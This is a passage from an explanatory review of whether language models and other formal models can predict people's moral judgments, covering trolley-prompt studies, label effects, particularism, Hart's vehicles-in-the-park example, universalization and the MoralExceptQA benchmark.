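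People and models differed more clearly in the motives they attributed to the physician. People rated the physician as no keener to help others after reporting the fraud than after staying silent (a change of −0.01 on a six-point scale), but every model's rating rose, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also suspected more hostility towards colleagues in a physician who reported the fraud, while the models' ratings showed no consistent change. The models' ratings therefore reflected people's admiration for whistleblowers but lacked much of their suspicion.

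### Labels, refusals and the word "no"

A model's own answers to moral dilemmas can be far more uniform than people's. In 2024, Kazuhiro Takemoto gave several language models dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine and asked which outcome was better. Oh and Demberg (2025) report in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that most models, like people, spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but Takemoto found their decisions more uncompromising than people's. According to Dillion and colleagues, a larger study that Takemoto published with Ahmad in 2025 found that models often come close to the worldwide average of people's preferences.

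Oh and Demberg doubt that such answers always express a preference about pedestrians. They reproduced Takemoto's results with a small Llama 2 model and then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model's choices changed, and often reversed. Takemoto's dilemmas also assigned some features to one label more often than to the other. If the option that spares the young is called "Case 1" in 60% of dilemmas, for example, a model that always answers "Case 1" will spare the young 60% of the time without responding to age. On a balanced set of dilemmas, some models no longer showed clear preferences on several features.

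The models were much more reliable when one option was clearly right. People are also least consistent on difficult cases, as Boerstler's kidney study found, but relabeling the patients would be unlikely to reverse people's choices.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) shows how much a conclusion about a model can depend on one prompt. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, approved of sacrificing one person to save five more often than GPT-4o did. They wondered whether better reasoning was making models more utilitarian. In their prompt, they named the trolley problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no answer.

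Himmelreich repeated the test in March 2026 with four OpenAI models and several wordings. The table shows how often each model approved of the sacrifice in 100 answers per wording. In the trolley case, someone pulls a lever to divert the trolley, and in the footbridge case, someone pushes a person in front of it.

| Dilemma and wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini (reasoning) | o3 (reasoning) |
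|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, original prompt | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Trolley, situation described | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Trolley, "Is it morally permissible?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Footbridge, original prompt | 0% | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| Footbridge, situation described | 0% | 0% | 71% | 43% |
| Footbridge, "Is it morally permissible?" | 0% | 92% | 53% | 9% |

GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever only 14% of the time, mainly because it usually gave no verdict. It answered "no" 17% of the time, and the other 69% of its answers were refusals or discussions without a verdict. Once the prompt described the situation, it approved every time. The earlier contrast on the trolley problem was therefore largely between answering and not answering.

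In the footbridge case, refusals hid a real difference between o3-mini and GPT-4o. With the original prompt, o3-mini refused 86% of the time. With a description, it always answered, and it approved of pushing far more often than GPT-4o did. But the last two rows show that no single figure captures a model's view. Some of the change between those rows could be reasonable, since a person may think an act is permissible without thinking one should do it. That distinction would hardly explain why o3 moved in the other direction, from 43% to 9%.

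GPT-4o's answers also changed between dates. It approved of pulling the lever in 30% of answers on March 5 and in 14% on March 14, with the same prompt and the same version of the model. Himmelreich suspects that the software around the model, such as its safety filters, had changed.

Himmelreich did not compare the models' answers with people's. Other researchers have, and found models more biased than people. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) found that both people and models tended to reject sacrificing some to save others in complex dilemmas, but the models were more affected by whether the dilemma was framed personally. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported that language models show stronger biases than people in moral decisions, including a bias towards inaction. People have this bias too, and often judge a harm more harshly when someone causes it than when someone lets it happen.

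A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no", because "no" usually means doing nothing. Himmelreich reversed the trolley question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone and "no" meant pulling it. GPT-4o most often answered "no" both to this question (55%) and to a version that asked "Should you pull the lever?" (59%), so its most common verdict reversed. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to both at least 91% of the time. The two reasoning models switched between "yes" and "no" so that their verdict stayed the same.

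### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates three questions that other studies often combine: whether it is right to report a crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would. The researchers asked six models these questions about someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. They varied the seriousness of the crime, from padding an expense claim by $20 to an assault that puts the victim in hospital, and the culprit's relationship to the witness, from stranger to family member.

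Every model usually answered yes to the first question, with a median above 90% across the combinations of crime and relationship. On average, the models also answered that they would report the crime themselves more than 90% of the time. But they predicted that people would report it only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was a friend or relative. For example, when a best friend burgles a house, o3-mini answered that reporting it is right but that loyalty keeps people from doing so.

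The models can therefore represent loyalty when they predict people's behavior, even though it has little influence on their own moral verdicts. A researcher who treated those verdicts as predictions of behavior would wrongly conclude that the models don't account for relationships. The difference between the verdicts and the predictions isn't necessarily a failure, since people sometimes do things they consider wrong.

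The study gives little evidence that the predictions are accurate. The only direct check used 80 scenarios and four annotators, who decided whether each case *should* be reported rather than whether people would report it. The models' predictions correlated strongly with these decisions, but that may only be because both depended on how serious the crime was. In a further test on four versions of OLMo, an open model, the predicted share of people who would report ranged from 11% to 78%, so the four versions cannot all be accurate.

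The most useful question for modeling moral judgment would be a fourth one, whether people *think* it is right to report a friend. A model might answer this correctly even if its own verdict and its prediction of people's behavior are both wrong. The prompts about what share of people would choose each rating come closest to testing this.

### Have newer models improved?

Dillion and colleagues gave three generations of OpenAI models the same 144 scenarios, which makes their study the best evidence of progress.

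| | GPT-3.5 (2023) | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the model's own ratings | 1.92 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual spread of people's ratings | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual confusion | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Correlation between the model's confidence and its error (should be negative) | −0.21 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

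The error roughly halved, and GPT-5 was much better at predicting which scenarios would confuse people, though the confusion figures also include Schröder's scenarios. GPT-5's error of 1.00 means it still typically missed people's average by about a point, while the averages from two random halves of the participants differed by only 0.23. Qwen-3-32B had the lowest error of all, at 0.57, so progress doesn't depend only on building larger or newer flagship models.

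The last row of the table shows no improvement. GPT-5's confidence in a rating did not predict how far that rating was from people's average. A researcher therefore can't rely on a model's high-confidence ratings and ask people only about the rest.

Models have become less sensitive to wording in some cases. Both reasoning models gave steady answers about the trolley dilemma, but neither did about the footbridge dilemma, where people's intuitions also conflict more. It is harder to tell whether models' preferences on Moral Machine dilemmas have become less extreme, because the early measurements partly reflected labels and unbalanced data. A model's own answers still tend to cluster around one verdict, and asking GPT-5 the same question repeatedly was among the weakest ways to recover the spread of people's answers.

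All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show how the much stronger models of 2026 would do. Greater ability might help them notice that a trap is for rats, not cats. But Binz and colleagues found that training a language model to be an assistant makes it worse at predicting people, especially in recent models. Models that improve at other tasks therefore won't necessarily get better at predicting people's moral judgments.

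## Is there a reason in principle why moral judgment would escape a model?

A model that rates a trap for rats like a trap for cats may simply need more training. But some philosophers have argued that part of moral judgment would escape any model, however good. Arguments of this kind often run together three claims:

- *No code*: no finite list of rules yields people's moral verdicts.
- *No computation*: no computable function yields them. A function is computable if some step-by-step procedure can work out its output from its input.
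- *No learning*: nobody could learn such a function from the cases available.

In this debate, a "rule" is a general statement of which facts make an act right or wrong, in words a person could apply. Moral verdicts could therefore be computable even if no set of such rules yields them. For example, a neural network with billions of weights computes a function, but nobody could turn the weights into rules a person could follow.

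The claim that no computation exists is the strongest of the three and the easiest to answer, at least when people judge a written description. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible 1,000-word texts is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, which is finite. For each text, some share of a given population would call the conduct wrong, and a table could in principle list all these shares, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Looking up an entry in a finite table is a computation. Nobody could ever fill in the table, but that affects whether the computation can be learned, not whether it exists.

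Learning is difficult because past cases alone never single out one function. Suppose that 20 yes/no facts describe every case, which gives 1,048,576 possible cases. A learner who has seen the verdicts on 1,000 of them could fill in the rest in 2^1,047,576 ways, all of which fit the known verdicts. The learner can generalize only by favoring some of these ways over others. This is equally true of people, and of models that predict choices between laptops. Whether a model generalizes as people do is an empirical question, and tests on held-out cases provide evidence about it. Counterexamples to proposed rules don't, because they bear only on whether there is a code.

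### Kindness and the number series

McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) gives the classic argument that morality can't be reduced to a code. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes what matters is that somebody has a right. Suppose a teacher knows that a low grade will upset a student. A rule against upsetting people would require her to raise it, even though the other students have a right to the same standard. To be kind without doing wrong, she needs a sense of fairness to tell when feelings are not what counts. By the same reasoning, she needs all the other virtues too. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single sensitivity to what situations require, and compares it to perception.

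McDowell then denies that anyone could write down what such a person knows. However subtle the code, its own author would meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong to her, even if she hadn't changed her mind. He treats this as obvious to anyone unprejudiced and offers little direct evidence. He mostly argues against one reason for doubting it, the idea that anyone who judges consistently must be following some rule, whether or not they can state it.

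McDowell takes an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a man has learned to "add 2". The man writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is doing the same as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 is compatible with this continuation, so it never proved that a mental mechanism was guiding him along the series we had in mind. On McDowell's view, our confidence that other people will go on as we do rests on shared reactions and training, which Wittgenstein called a "form of life".

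The number series proves too much as an argument against models, because it applies equally to adding 2, which is about as codifiable as anything can be and which a pocket calculator can do. If the example shows that past cases never guarantee the next one, this is true of arithmetic as well as morals, and of people as well as machines.

McDowell's remark about codes is more persuasive. It fits the experience of researchers who replaced experts with equations, which had no term for the broken leg. But it is an argument against lists of rules, not against a system that learns from cases without them. McDowell is also describing a virtuous person, who gets the right answer. A model of ordinary judges has to match their verdicts, including their mistakes, and his argument doesn't show whether that is easier or harder than matching a virtuous person's.

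### When a reason changes sides

Jonathan Dancy, whom McDowell influenced, went further and argued for *particularism*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the main motivation for this view is that principles commonly have exceptions, which often have exceptions of their own. The strongest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers defensible holds that good moral thinking doesn't depend on moral principles, though some may exist.

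Dancy's main support for particularism is the *holism of reasons*. A feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count against it in another. For example, the fact that a joke will make everyone laugh is normally a reason to tell it. If the joke humiliates somebody in the room, the laughter makes telling it worse. Suppose people rate four versions of the case, with positive numbers for good conduct:

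| | Nobody laughs | Everyone laughs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless joke | 0 | 2 |
| Humiliating joke | −2 | −4 |

A model that adds up fixed weights can't reproduce these ratings, because it must give laughter the same effect in both rows. The additive model that fits best gives laughter a weight of zero, the average of +2 and −2. It therefore treats laughter as irrelevant, although laughter matters in every row. Adding one term for the combination solves the problem:

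rating = 2L − 2H − 4LH

Here L is 1 if people laugh and H is 1 if the joke humiliates someone. The last term is zero unless both are true. Laughter adds 2 when the joke is harmless and 2 − 4 = −2 when it humiliates someone.

A similar term can represent what McDowell calls *silencing*. He thinks that when a brave person sees that she must stay and help, she does not weigh the danger against the need. Danger would normally be a reason to leave, but in his view it is no reason at all here. An additive model always subtracts something for danger, but an interaction term can cancel that penalty when there is a need to help.

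Holism therefore rules out additive models with fixed weights, but not models with interactions. With 20 yes/no facts there are 190 possible pairs, and a model with a term for every combination of any size has 1,048,576 coefficients, one for each possible case. Such a model can reproduce any set of verdicts, even if the same fact counts for an act in some cases and against it in others. But fitting the model to some cases gives no information about the rest, so extreme holism would make moral judgment hard to learn from examples, even though a model could still compute it.

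It is an empirical question how often people count the same reason for an act in one case and against it in another. On the Moral Machine, a network that could learn any interaction did only slightly better than a model that mostly added up fixed weights. However, the website's designers had chosen features, such as being a child or a doctor, that probably seldom reverse in this way. Stories about jokes and promises may contain many more reversals.

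### Must right acts have something in common?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They describe someone who learns that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong. Then she learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges it right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again. Each time she changes her verdict, she has learned something new that can be stated without moral words.

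Their argument starts from how people learn words like "right". A child meets a limited number of examples and then applies the word to new cases, in ways that other people understand. If right acts had nothing in common apart from being right, the child couldn't learn from the examples how to apply the word to new cases. So there must be some pattern in the non-moral facts, even if nobody can state it.

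Particularists who deny that there is such a pattern call the moral *shapeless*. Tsu defends this thesis in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) and concludes that Jackson and his colleagues have given no compelling reason to reject it. One way to resist their argument is to say that the learner supplies part of what the examples lack. People learn the word "funny" from a limited number of jokes, and it may be hopeless to look for what funny jokes share apart from their effect on people. Children can still learn the word because they already laugh at many of the same things. McDowell's appeal to shared reactions suggests a similar account of "kind" and "wrong".

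If that is right, a model without those reactions would have a harder task than a child, but it might still succeed, because it could learn about the reactions from records of them. Similarly, a comedy club's booking agent with no sense of humor could learn a good deal from the audience's laughter.

Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, offered a computational model as an example of moral learning without principles. *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* explains that in *Moral Reasons* (1993) he grants that knowledge of particular cases can prepare someone for others, with a principle serving only as a "reminder" of the sort of importance a property can have. When Jackson and his colleagues challenged him to explain how anyone could learn right from wrong this way, he suggested in 1999 that neural networks might show how. He may be wrong about what such networks learn, but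 his particularism evidently doesn't require that moral judgment escape a model.

Shapelessness may not be unique to morality either. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that general factors can explain it, and that these are not specific to evaluative terms. If so, any trouble it causes for models of moral judgment should also appear in open-ended tasks with no moral content.

### Guarini's networks

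The philosopher Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by training small neural networks on moral cases. In every case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. The cases combine these actions with six possible motives, such as revenge or self-defense, and eight possible consequences, such as the suffering of many innocent people. The network receives a case one phrase at a time and keeps a record of its earlier processing, which lets later phrases change the effect of earlier ones. Its final output should be 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

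Guarini gave the network no moral principles. He trained it on 59 cases with verdicts, then tested it on 267 others. Training worked much better when the network received verdicts on parts of a case as the phrases came in, as well as a verdict at the end.

One group of cases came from Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion, in which you imagine waking up attached to a violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself within nine months. Guarini trained the network to treat letting someone die to escape such a burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape it as impermissible. The training set had only four cases of each kind, and the test set had 33 new cases of each kind. The network classified all 66 new cases as the training examples would suggest.

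Guarini then examined how the network had done this. The network classified the bare sentence "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, though it had not been trained on that sentence. When a meaningless placeholder replaced the verb in a case where Jill gains freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. In its internal representation of the cases, killing moved a case toward the impermissible side and escaping a burden moved it toward the permissible side. By one measure of distance, killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network's final output was "impermissible".

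Guarini concludes that the network had picked up *contributory standards*. Such a standard specifies whether a feature counts for or against an act, but how strongly it counts can vary from case to case. "Killing counts against an act" can be a contributory standard even if self-defense sometimes outweighs the killing. Although the network received no principles, its behavior looks more like the use of flexible principles than Dancy had suggested. *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996) had already used neural networks to argue for a similar middle position, in which moral knowledge is general but does not consist of exceptionless rules.

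Guarini also has a more general argument against extreme holism. If whether killing counted for or against an act depended entirely on the particular case, nothing learned about killing in one case would apply to the next, and a learner would have to store every verdict separately. People plainly can apply what they learn from one case to another. Dancy partly accepts this point, since he allows that a feature can count for or against an act by default, though the context can reverse it.

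But a learner could manage without defaults for single features. Someone might learn that laughter counts in favor of a joke when the joke has no victim and against it when it has one, and apply this to a new prank. This is still a pattern, though a more complicated one. Guarini's argument therefore refutes only a form of holism so extreme that it would make human moral learning impossible too.

The experiment supports a modest conclusion. Guarini chose the phrases, and the verdicts on the violinist cases followed a consistent scheme, so a network that found steady directions in them may only have recovered what was in its training data. An earlier version used the moral intuitions of 60 college students and, Graff (2024) reports, generalized to new examples with some accuracy. Both experiments show that a network can generalize from moral cases without being given principles, but the task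 was restricted, because people had already decided which facts could matter.

### No vehicles in the park

The *problem of relevance* is deciding which facts matter. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958, 1961) gave the standard illustration, a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart said general words have an *open texture*, meaning that they have clear cases but no definition settles in advance how they apply to every case that might arise. His critic Lon Fuller added the example of a truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial.

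Suppose a model has to predict whether people will say that something breaks the rule, and knows only whether it has wheels, whether it has an engine and whether it can carry a person:

| | Wheels | Engine | Can carry a person | What else might matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing unusual |
| Ambulance | Yes | Yes | Yes | A jogger has collapsed on the path |
| Truck on a pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody will ever drive it |
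| Electric toy car | Yes | Yes | Yes | It is slow, and a child is enjoying it |

The model must give all four the same answer. Its designer could add a feature for ambulances, but it would fail when an ambulance crew drove in to eat lunch by the pond. A feature for emergencies would handle that case, but people might disagree about what counts as an emergency. Each addition is easy to compute, but the designer can't know when the list is complete.

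Hart argued that legislators can't complete it either, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. When a child brings a toy car to the park, somebody has to weigh the peace of the park against the child's fun, perhaps for the first time. "Vehicle" is not a moral word, so this difficulty again comes from openness rather than moral content. Experiments can measure whether people follow a rule's wording or its purpose in such cases.

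Graff's moral example is a robot that reminds an elderly patient to take his medicine. If he refuses, the robot has to choose whether to tell his family. The right choice depends on whether he can still decide for himself, whether his relatives are overbearing, and much else. A rule could refer to relatives who are "appropriately concerned", but appropriate concern can show in a tone of voice or in how often they visit, so the designer would need further rules to recognize it.

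The problem of relevance has two parts, which call for different answers. The first is finding the relevant facts among those the model has. *Rules* argues that no living creature could search all its rules in real time for those that apply, and proposes neural networks as an alternative. A network doesn't have to search, because every part of the input can affect the output directly. Language models process text in a similar way, and Delphi often responded correctly to added details. Nothing suggests that models are unable in principle to find the relevant facts, though they still miss relevant details that most people notice.

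The other part is getting the relevant facts into the input. A written case leaves out most of what a witness would know, including tones of voice and shared memories. People who read the case lack those facts too, so the omission doesn't prevent a model given the same text from matching their verdicts. It does limit how well the model could predict the verdict of the patient's daughter, who was in the room.

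A model may also learn a stand-in for the relevant fact. In another of Graff's examples, a robot trained to stop a patient from buying food that contains gluten may have learned only to object to anything shaped like bread. Both rules fit the training cases, but they give different answers once a shop starts selling gluten-free bread. People know why gluten matters, so they adapt at once. This is a more practical version of the number series problem, and new technologies keep producing such cases. The risk is a good reason to test models on unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that every model will fail.

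### Hard choices

Hart thought that officials have to make a choice in the unclear cases, because the rule leaves them nothing to discover. The philosopher Ruth Chang has a theory of similar choices, in which a person's reasons don't settle what to do. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses this theory to argue that some decisions are beyond any AI system.

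In Chang's example, you have tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and neither tastes better overall. If they were equally good, a small improvement to the pie, such as whipped cream, would make it the better choice. You may find that it doesn't, in which case the pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good. Chang says that the two are *on a par*. Ignorance can't explain the difficulty of comparing them, because you know how both taste. The same may hold for more serious choices, such as how to divide scarce medical resources in a pandemic.

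Chang thinks a person can still choose rationally between options that are on a par by committing to one of them. The commitment creates a new reason. For example, someone who commits to a cause gains a reason to spend time on it.

Goodman concludes that AI can't resolve a choice between options whose values can't be placed on one scale. Machine learning requires an objective function, which reduces success to a single number, and no such function can represent those values. An observer who sees Alice choose the pie over the sorbet also can't infer that she thinks the pie is at least as good.

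This objection may be sound against a machine that tries to find the best option, but it doesn't apply to one that predicts choices. A predictive model's objective function measures how far its predictions are from people's answers, so it doesn't have to measure how good the options are. Peterson and colleagues' unconstrained network, for instance, predicted choices between gambles without assigning a value to either one.

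Even a simple choice model can produce the behavior in Chang's example. If the pie and the sorbet have the same value and the cream adds 0.3, the logit formula predicts that you will choose the improved pie over the sorbet 57% of the time, so the small improvement doesn't settle the choice. The formula also predicts 57% for the improved pie over the plain one, which is too low for someone who likes cream. This is the familiar problem with two nearly identical laptops. The example shows that choices between options on a par can still follow a regular pattern. It doesn't refute Chang, whose claim is about the worth of the options, not how often people choose them.

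A commitment could still be hard to predict before someone makes it. Goodman cites evidence that people often form preferences in the act of choosing, so an observer may have no earlier preference on which to base a prediction. Afterwards, the commitment should make the person more predictable, because it gives her a lasting reason. In the kidney experiments, people mostly stuck to their own usual choice even on controversial pairs. Some of those pairs may not have been hard in Chang's sense, but people's answers to difficult moral questions were far from random.

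Parity does rule out one kind of justification. If two options are on a par, neither is better, so a model's prediction that 70% of people will choose one can't show that it is better. Goodman's main example is the design of a fair hiring algorithm. Mathematicians have shown that several attractive definitions of fairness generally can't all hold at once, and Goodman argues that people have to commit to one. A survey might well predict which definition most people would pick, but the employer would still have to defend using it.

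### Does moral knowledge require a shared life?

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita argues that people acquire moral knowledge by living with others. We learn what an insult or a betrayal is by taking part in relationships and watching other people's. He argues that a machine can't have such experiences, so there is little reason to expect it to choose as we would. His example is an emergency room with too many victims of a car crash. The doctors keep revising their judgments as new medical and moral facts emerge, and DeVita contends that this mixture of facts is too complex to compute.

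The obvious objection is that a model could learn from data on people's judgments without having the experiences behind them. DeVita's first reply is that people break rules, change their minds and deviate from ideal rationality, and that a machine built on logic or mathematics could hardly imitate this. But models that predict people don't assume ideal rationality. Prospect theory describes systematic departures from rational choice with quite simple mathematics.

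DeVita's other replies are stronger, but most of them are objections to letting a model make the decision, not to predicting what a given group of people will say. He points out that what most people in a dataset judge right may not be right, that someone has to decide whose judgments to use, and that people disagree about whether a patient's health matters more than time on the waiting list. He also cites evidence that people choose differently when they know their choices will train an AI system. This does affect prediction, because the recorded verdicts might not be the ones people would otherwise give.

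Graff makes the argument more carefully. When we teach a child that an act was wrong, we label it wrong, but we also ask how she would feel in the other person's place, and our tone of voice shows how serious it was. She understands because she shares our biology and much of our upbringing. A network typically gets only the label, so it may generalize in ways no person would, as image classifiers do when tiny changes to a picture of a panda make them classify it as a gibbon.

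Language models weaken part of this contrast. They learn from enormous amounts of text in which people explain, excuse and accuse, so they have far more than labels to learn from, but they still lack the relationships. Their results on moral cases are mixed, which makes the argument hard to settle. Some models failed to respond to changes of wording that few people would miss, but they handled more natural changes well.

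Graff grants that a system trained on examples could in principle do the right thing at least as often as a good person, but objects that we couldn't know this beforehand. When a person makes a moral mistake, her apology and her reasons give us some evidence that she has understood the correction. Graff thinks that with a network we have only its record on past cases, which might not continue. This is a serious reason for caution about giving a model authority, but past performance is also the main evidence for many other predictive models, including those of consumer choice.

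Graff also thinks that machines may suit some limited public decisions in which designers can list nearly all the relevant facts and say exactly how they count. Graff's example is disaster triage, much the same task that DeVita considers too complex to compute. Most countries already use checklists or decision trees for triage, partly because people want such decisions to be impersonal. A checklist makes the task restricted by excluding facts that an individual doctor might consider relevant. A model could reproduce the checklist's answers perfectly and still fail to predict what that doctor would have decided without it.

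## Do models of how people reason handle new moral cases better?

A triage checklist gives an answer for every new patient because its rules specify how to combine the facts. Some psychologists have tried to write down a similar procedure that people might follow when making ordinary moral judgments, then test it on cases they didn't use to fit it. Delphi had to extend patterns in the verdicts it learned from, whereas a procedure that matches how people reason should still predict their verdicts when new cases look quite different from earlier ones.

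### Moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail took this approach to the trolley problem in *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007), borrowing an idea from linguistics. Speakers can tell whether a sentence they have never heard is grammatical, usually without being able to state the rule. Mikhail proposed that people judge unfamiliar acts in a similar way.

Most people approve of pulling a lever to send a trolley onto a side track, but not of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Both acts kill one person to save five, so a model that only counts deaths must treat them alike.

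In Mikhail's account, people turn each story into a structured description before they judge it. They put the events in order, work out what causes what, and mark the effects as good or bad. They then infer which effects the person acting intends, either as a goal or as a means to it, and which are side effects. They assume the person means well unless the story suggests otherwise. They also notice whether the description contains a prohibited act, such as battery (harmful contact without consent).

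The structure matters because a further rule, a version of the *doctrine of double effect*, permits an otherwise prohibited harm if the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs it, and no better option exists. Someone who pulls the lever causes a death as a side effect of saving five people, whereas someone who pushes the man commits battery as a means of saving them.

The account also predicts judgments in new cases. Suppose the side track loops back toward the five people, so that diverting the trolley saves them only if something on the loop stops it. In one version, a man's body stops it. In another, a heavy object behind the man stops it, and he dies as a side effect. The physical action is the same in both, but the grammar predicts more approval for the second. A 2007 study by Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, including Mikhail, found this difference, but it was much smaller than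 the difference between the lever and the footbridge. Whether a harm is a means or a side effect therefore seems to influence people's verdicts, but it can't fully explain why they object to pushing.

### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Many people think it is wrong not to vote, even though a single vote almost never decides a national election and staying at home is legal and common. This judgment is harder to explain than those about trolley cases, which involve obvious harm. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that people judge acts like not voting by imagining what would happen if everybody felt free to do the same.

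The words "felt free to" are important. If everybody became a dentist, society would collapse, but becoming a dentist isn't wrong. If everybody merely felt free to become one, as they presumably do already, nothing bad would happen, because most people don't want to. The prediction therefore depends on the number of *interested parties*, the people who would do something if they thought it was morally acceptable:

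P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

Here nᵢ is the number of interested parties, U(nᵢ) is how well things go overall if they all act, and U(0) is how well things go if nobody does. τ sets how strongly the difference between U(nᵢ) and U(0) affects the judgment, and β sets how strict people are when there is no difference. This is the logit formula from choice models, used to compare two imagined outcomes instead of two products.

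Suppose a new fishing hook lets each person catch more fish, but the fish will die out if too many people use it. Suppose also that U(0) is 0, τ is 0.5 and β is 0. If only two people want the hook and the total would rise to 2 if they used it, the formula predicts that 73% of people will find using it acceptable. If fifteen want it and the total would fall to −4 if they used it, the formula predicts 12%.

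Levine and colleagues call this a *threshold problem*, because the act is harmless until enough people do it. Such problems are useful for testing universalization because other accounts make different predictions about them. In one experiment, participants read about twenty vacationers who fish in a lake. If fewer than three switch to a new hook, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish are certain to die out by the end of the summer. A man named John wants to use the hook, and the experiment varied how many of the others were interested too. The researchers made it clear that the others would not actually use it and excluded participants who didn't believe this.

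| How people might judge John | What should happen as more people want the hook |
|---|---|
| By universalization | Approval drops sharply once their number passes the threshold |
| By the actual outcome | Approval stays the same, because only John will use the hook |
| By the outcome, assuming that everyone interested will go ahead | Approval dips near the threshold, then recovers because the fish are doomed anyway |
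| By whether a rule forbids it | Approval stays the same |
| By how many others seem to think it wrong | Approval may fall, but wherever the threshold is |

The researchers concluded from this experiment that neither the rule account nor either version of the outcome account could explain people's judgments. A follow-up that also varied the threshold ruled out the account based on other people's opinions. Further experiments found signs of universalization in children aged 4 to 11, although the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had thought such reasoning appeared only in adults, typically after philosophical training. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a later review, treats the results as evidence that people judge by asking what everyone affected could agree to.

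Levine and colleagues also compared the formula with people's judgments numerically, using both idealized values of U and people's own sense of the consequences. A close numerical fit would be less impressive than the pattern in the table, because researchers can adjust τ and β to match the data, whereas the story fixes the threshold where approval should fall. If the lake could support fifteen hooks instead of seven, the formula would give a new prediction without new data, which is an advantage over an equation fitted to past verdicts.

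In another experiment, participants judged whether different explanations of why an act was wrong were convincing. For threshold problems, they endorsed "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses, but "because that harmed someone" in only 20%. However, they also endorsed the first explanation in 52% of responses about acts such as hitting a person, which are plainly wrong even if nobody else does them. Finding an explanation convincing is therefore weak evidence that someone used it to reach the verdict, and the fishing experiments are better evidence.

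The researchers don't claim that universalization is the only way people make moral judgments, or even the main one.

### When people accept breaking a rule

Queues have a simple rule, but people readily make exceptions to it. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) combined three sets of experiments on such exceptions into MoralExceptQA, a test for language models.

The first set comes from a study of queues by Awad, Levine and others, with 403 participants. The researchers varied how long someone would delay the line, how badly off the person would be without cutting in, and whether cutting in would defeat the purpose of having a line. Among 86 people, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours cut in. Someone who was given a rotten apple has a different kind of claim,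 because they have already waited in line without getting what they waited for.

The second set is about property. A stranger offers a man named Hank money to damage the house of Hank's neighbor, or threatens to kill Hank's son if he refuses. Only 3% of participants thought it was acceptable for Hank to break all the windows for $100, but 87% thought it was acceptable to paint over a mural by the neighbor's daughter to save his son. The third set uses a rule the researchers invented, a ban on cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. In some versions, the ban protects children's art from splashes, and in others it protects an art class from noise. A child who cannonballs with a big splash but no noise breaks the ban in both versions, but defeats its purpose only when it is meant to prevent splashes.

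These examples suggest a three-step procedure: work out what the rule is for, decide whether breaking it would defeat that purpose, and weigh what else people would gain or lose. Jin and colleagues built these steps into a prompt called MoralCoT. They asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, a series of questions about each case, adding each answer to the prompt before asking the next question. The last question was whether breaking the rule was acceptable, and they compared the model's answers to it with the majority verdict on each of 148 vignettes.

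| | Accuracy | F1, all cases | F1, queues | F1, property | F1, cannonballing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 60.8% | 46.0 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| Delphi | 61.3% | 48.5 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 44.3 |
| InstructGPT | 64.4% | 53.9 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 66.1% | 64.5 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

F1 is a weighted average over the two answers, so a model that almost never accepts an exception scores lower. The extra questions raised F1 considerably, but they raised accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, or two or three vignettes, which is less than the variation between different wordings of the prompt. The plain model made nearly all its errors by sticking to the rule when people would make an exception, while about a third of MoralCoT's errors were in the other direction.

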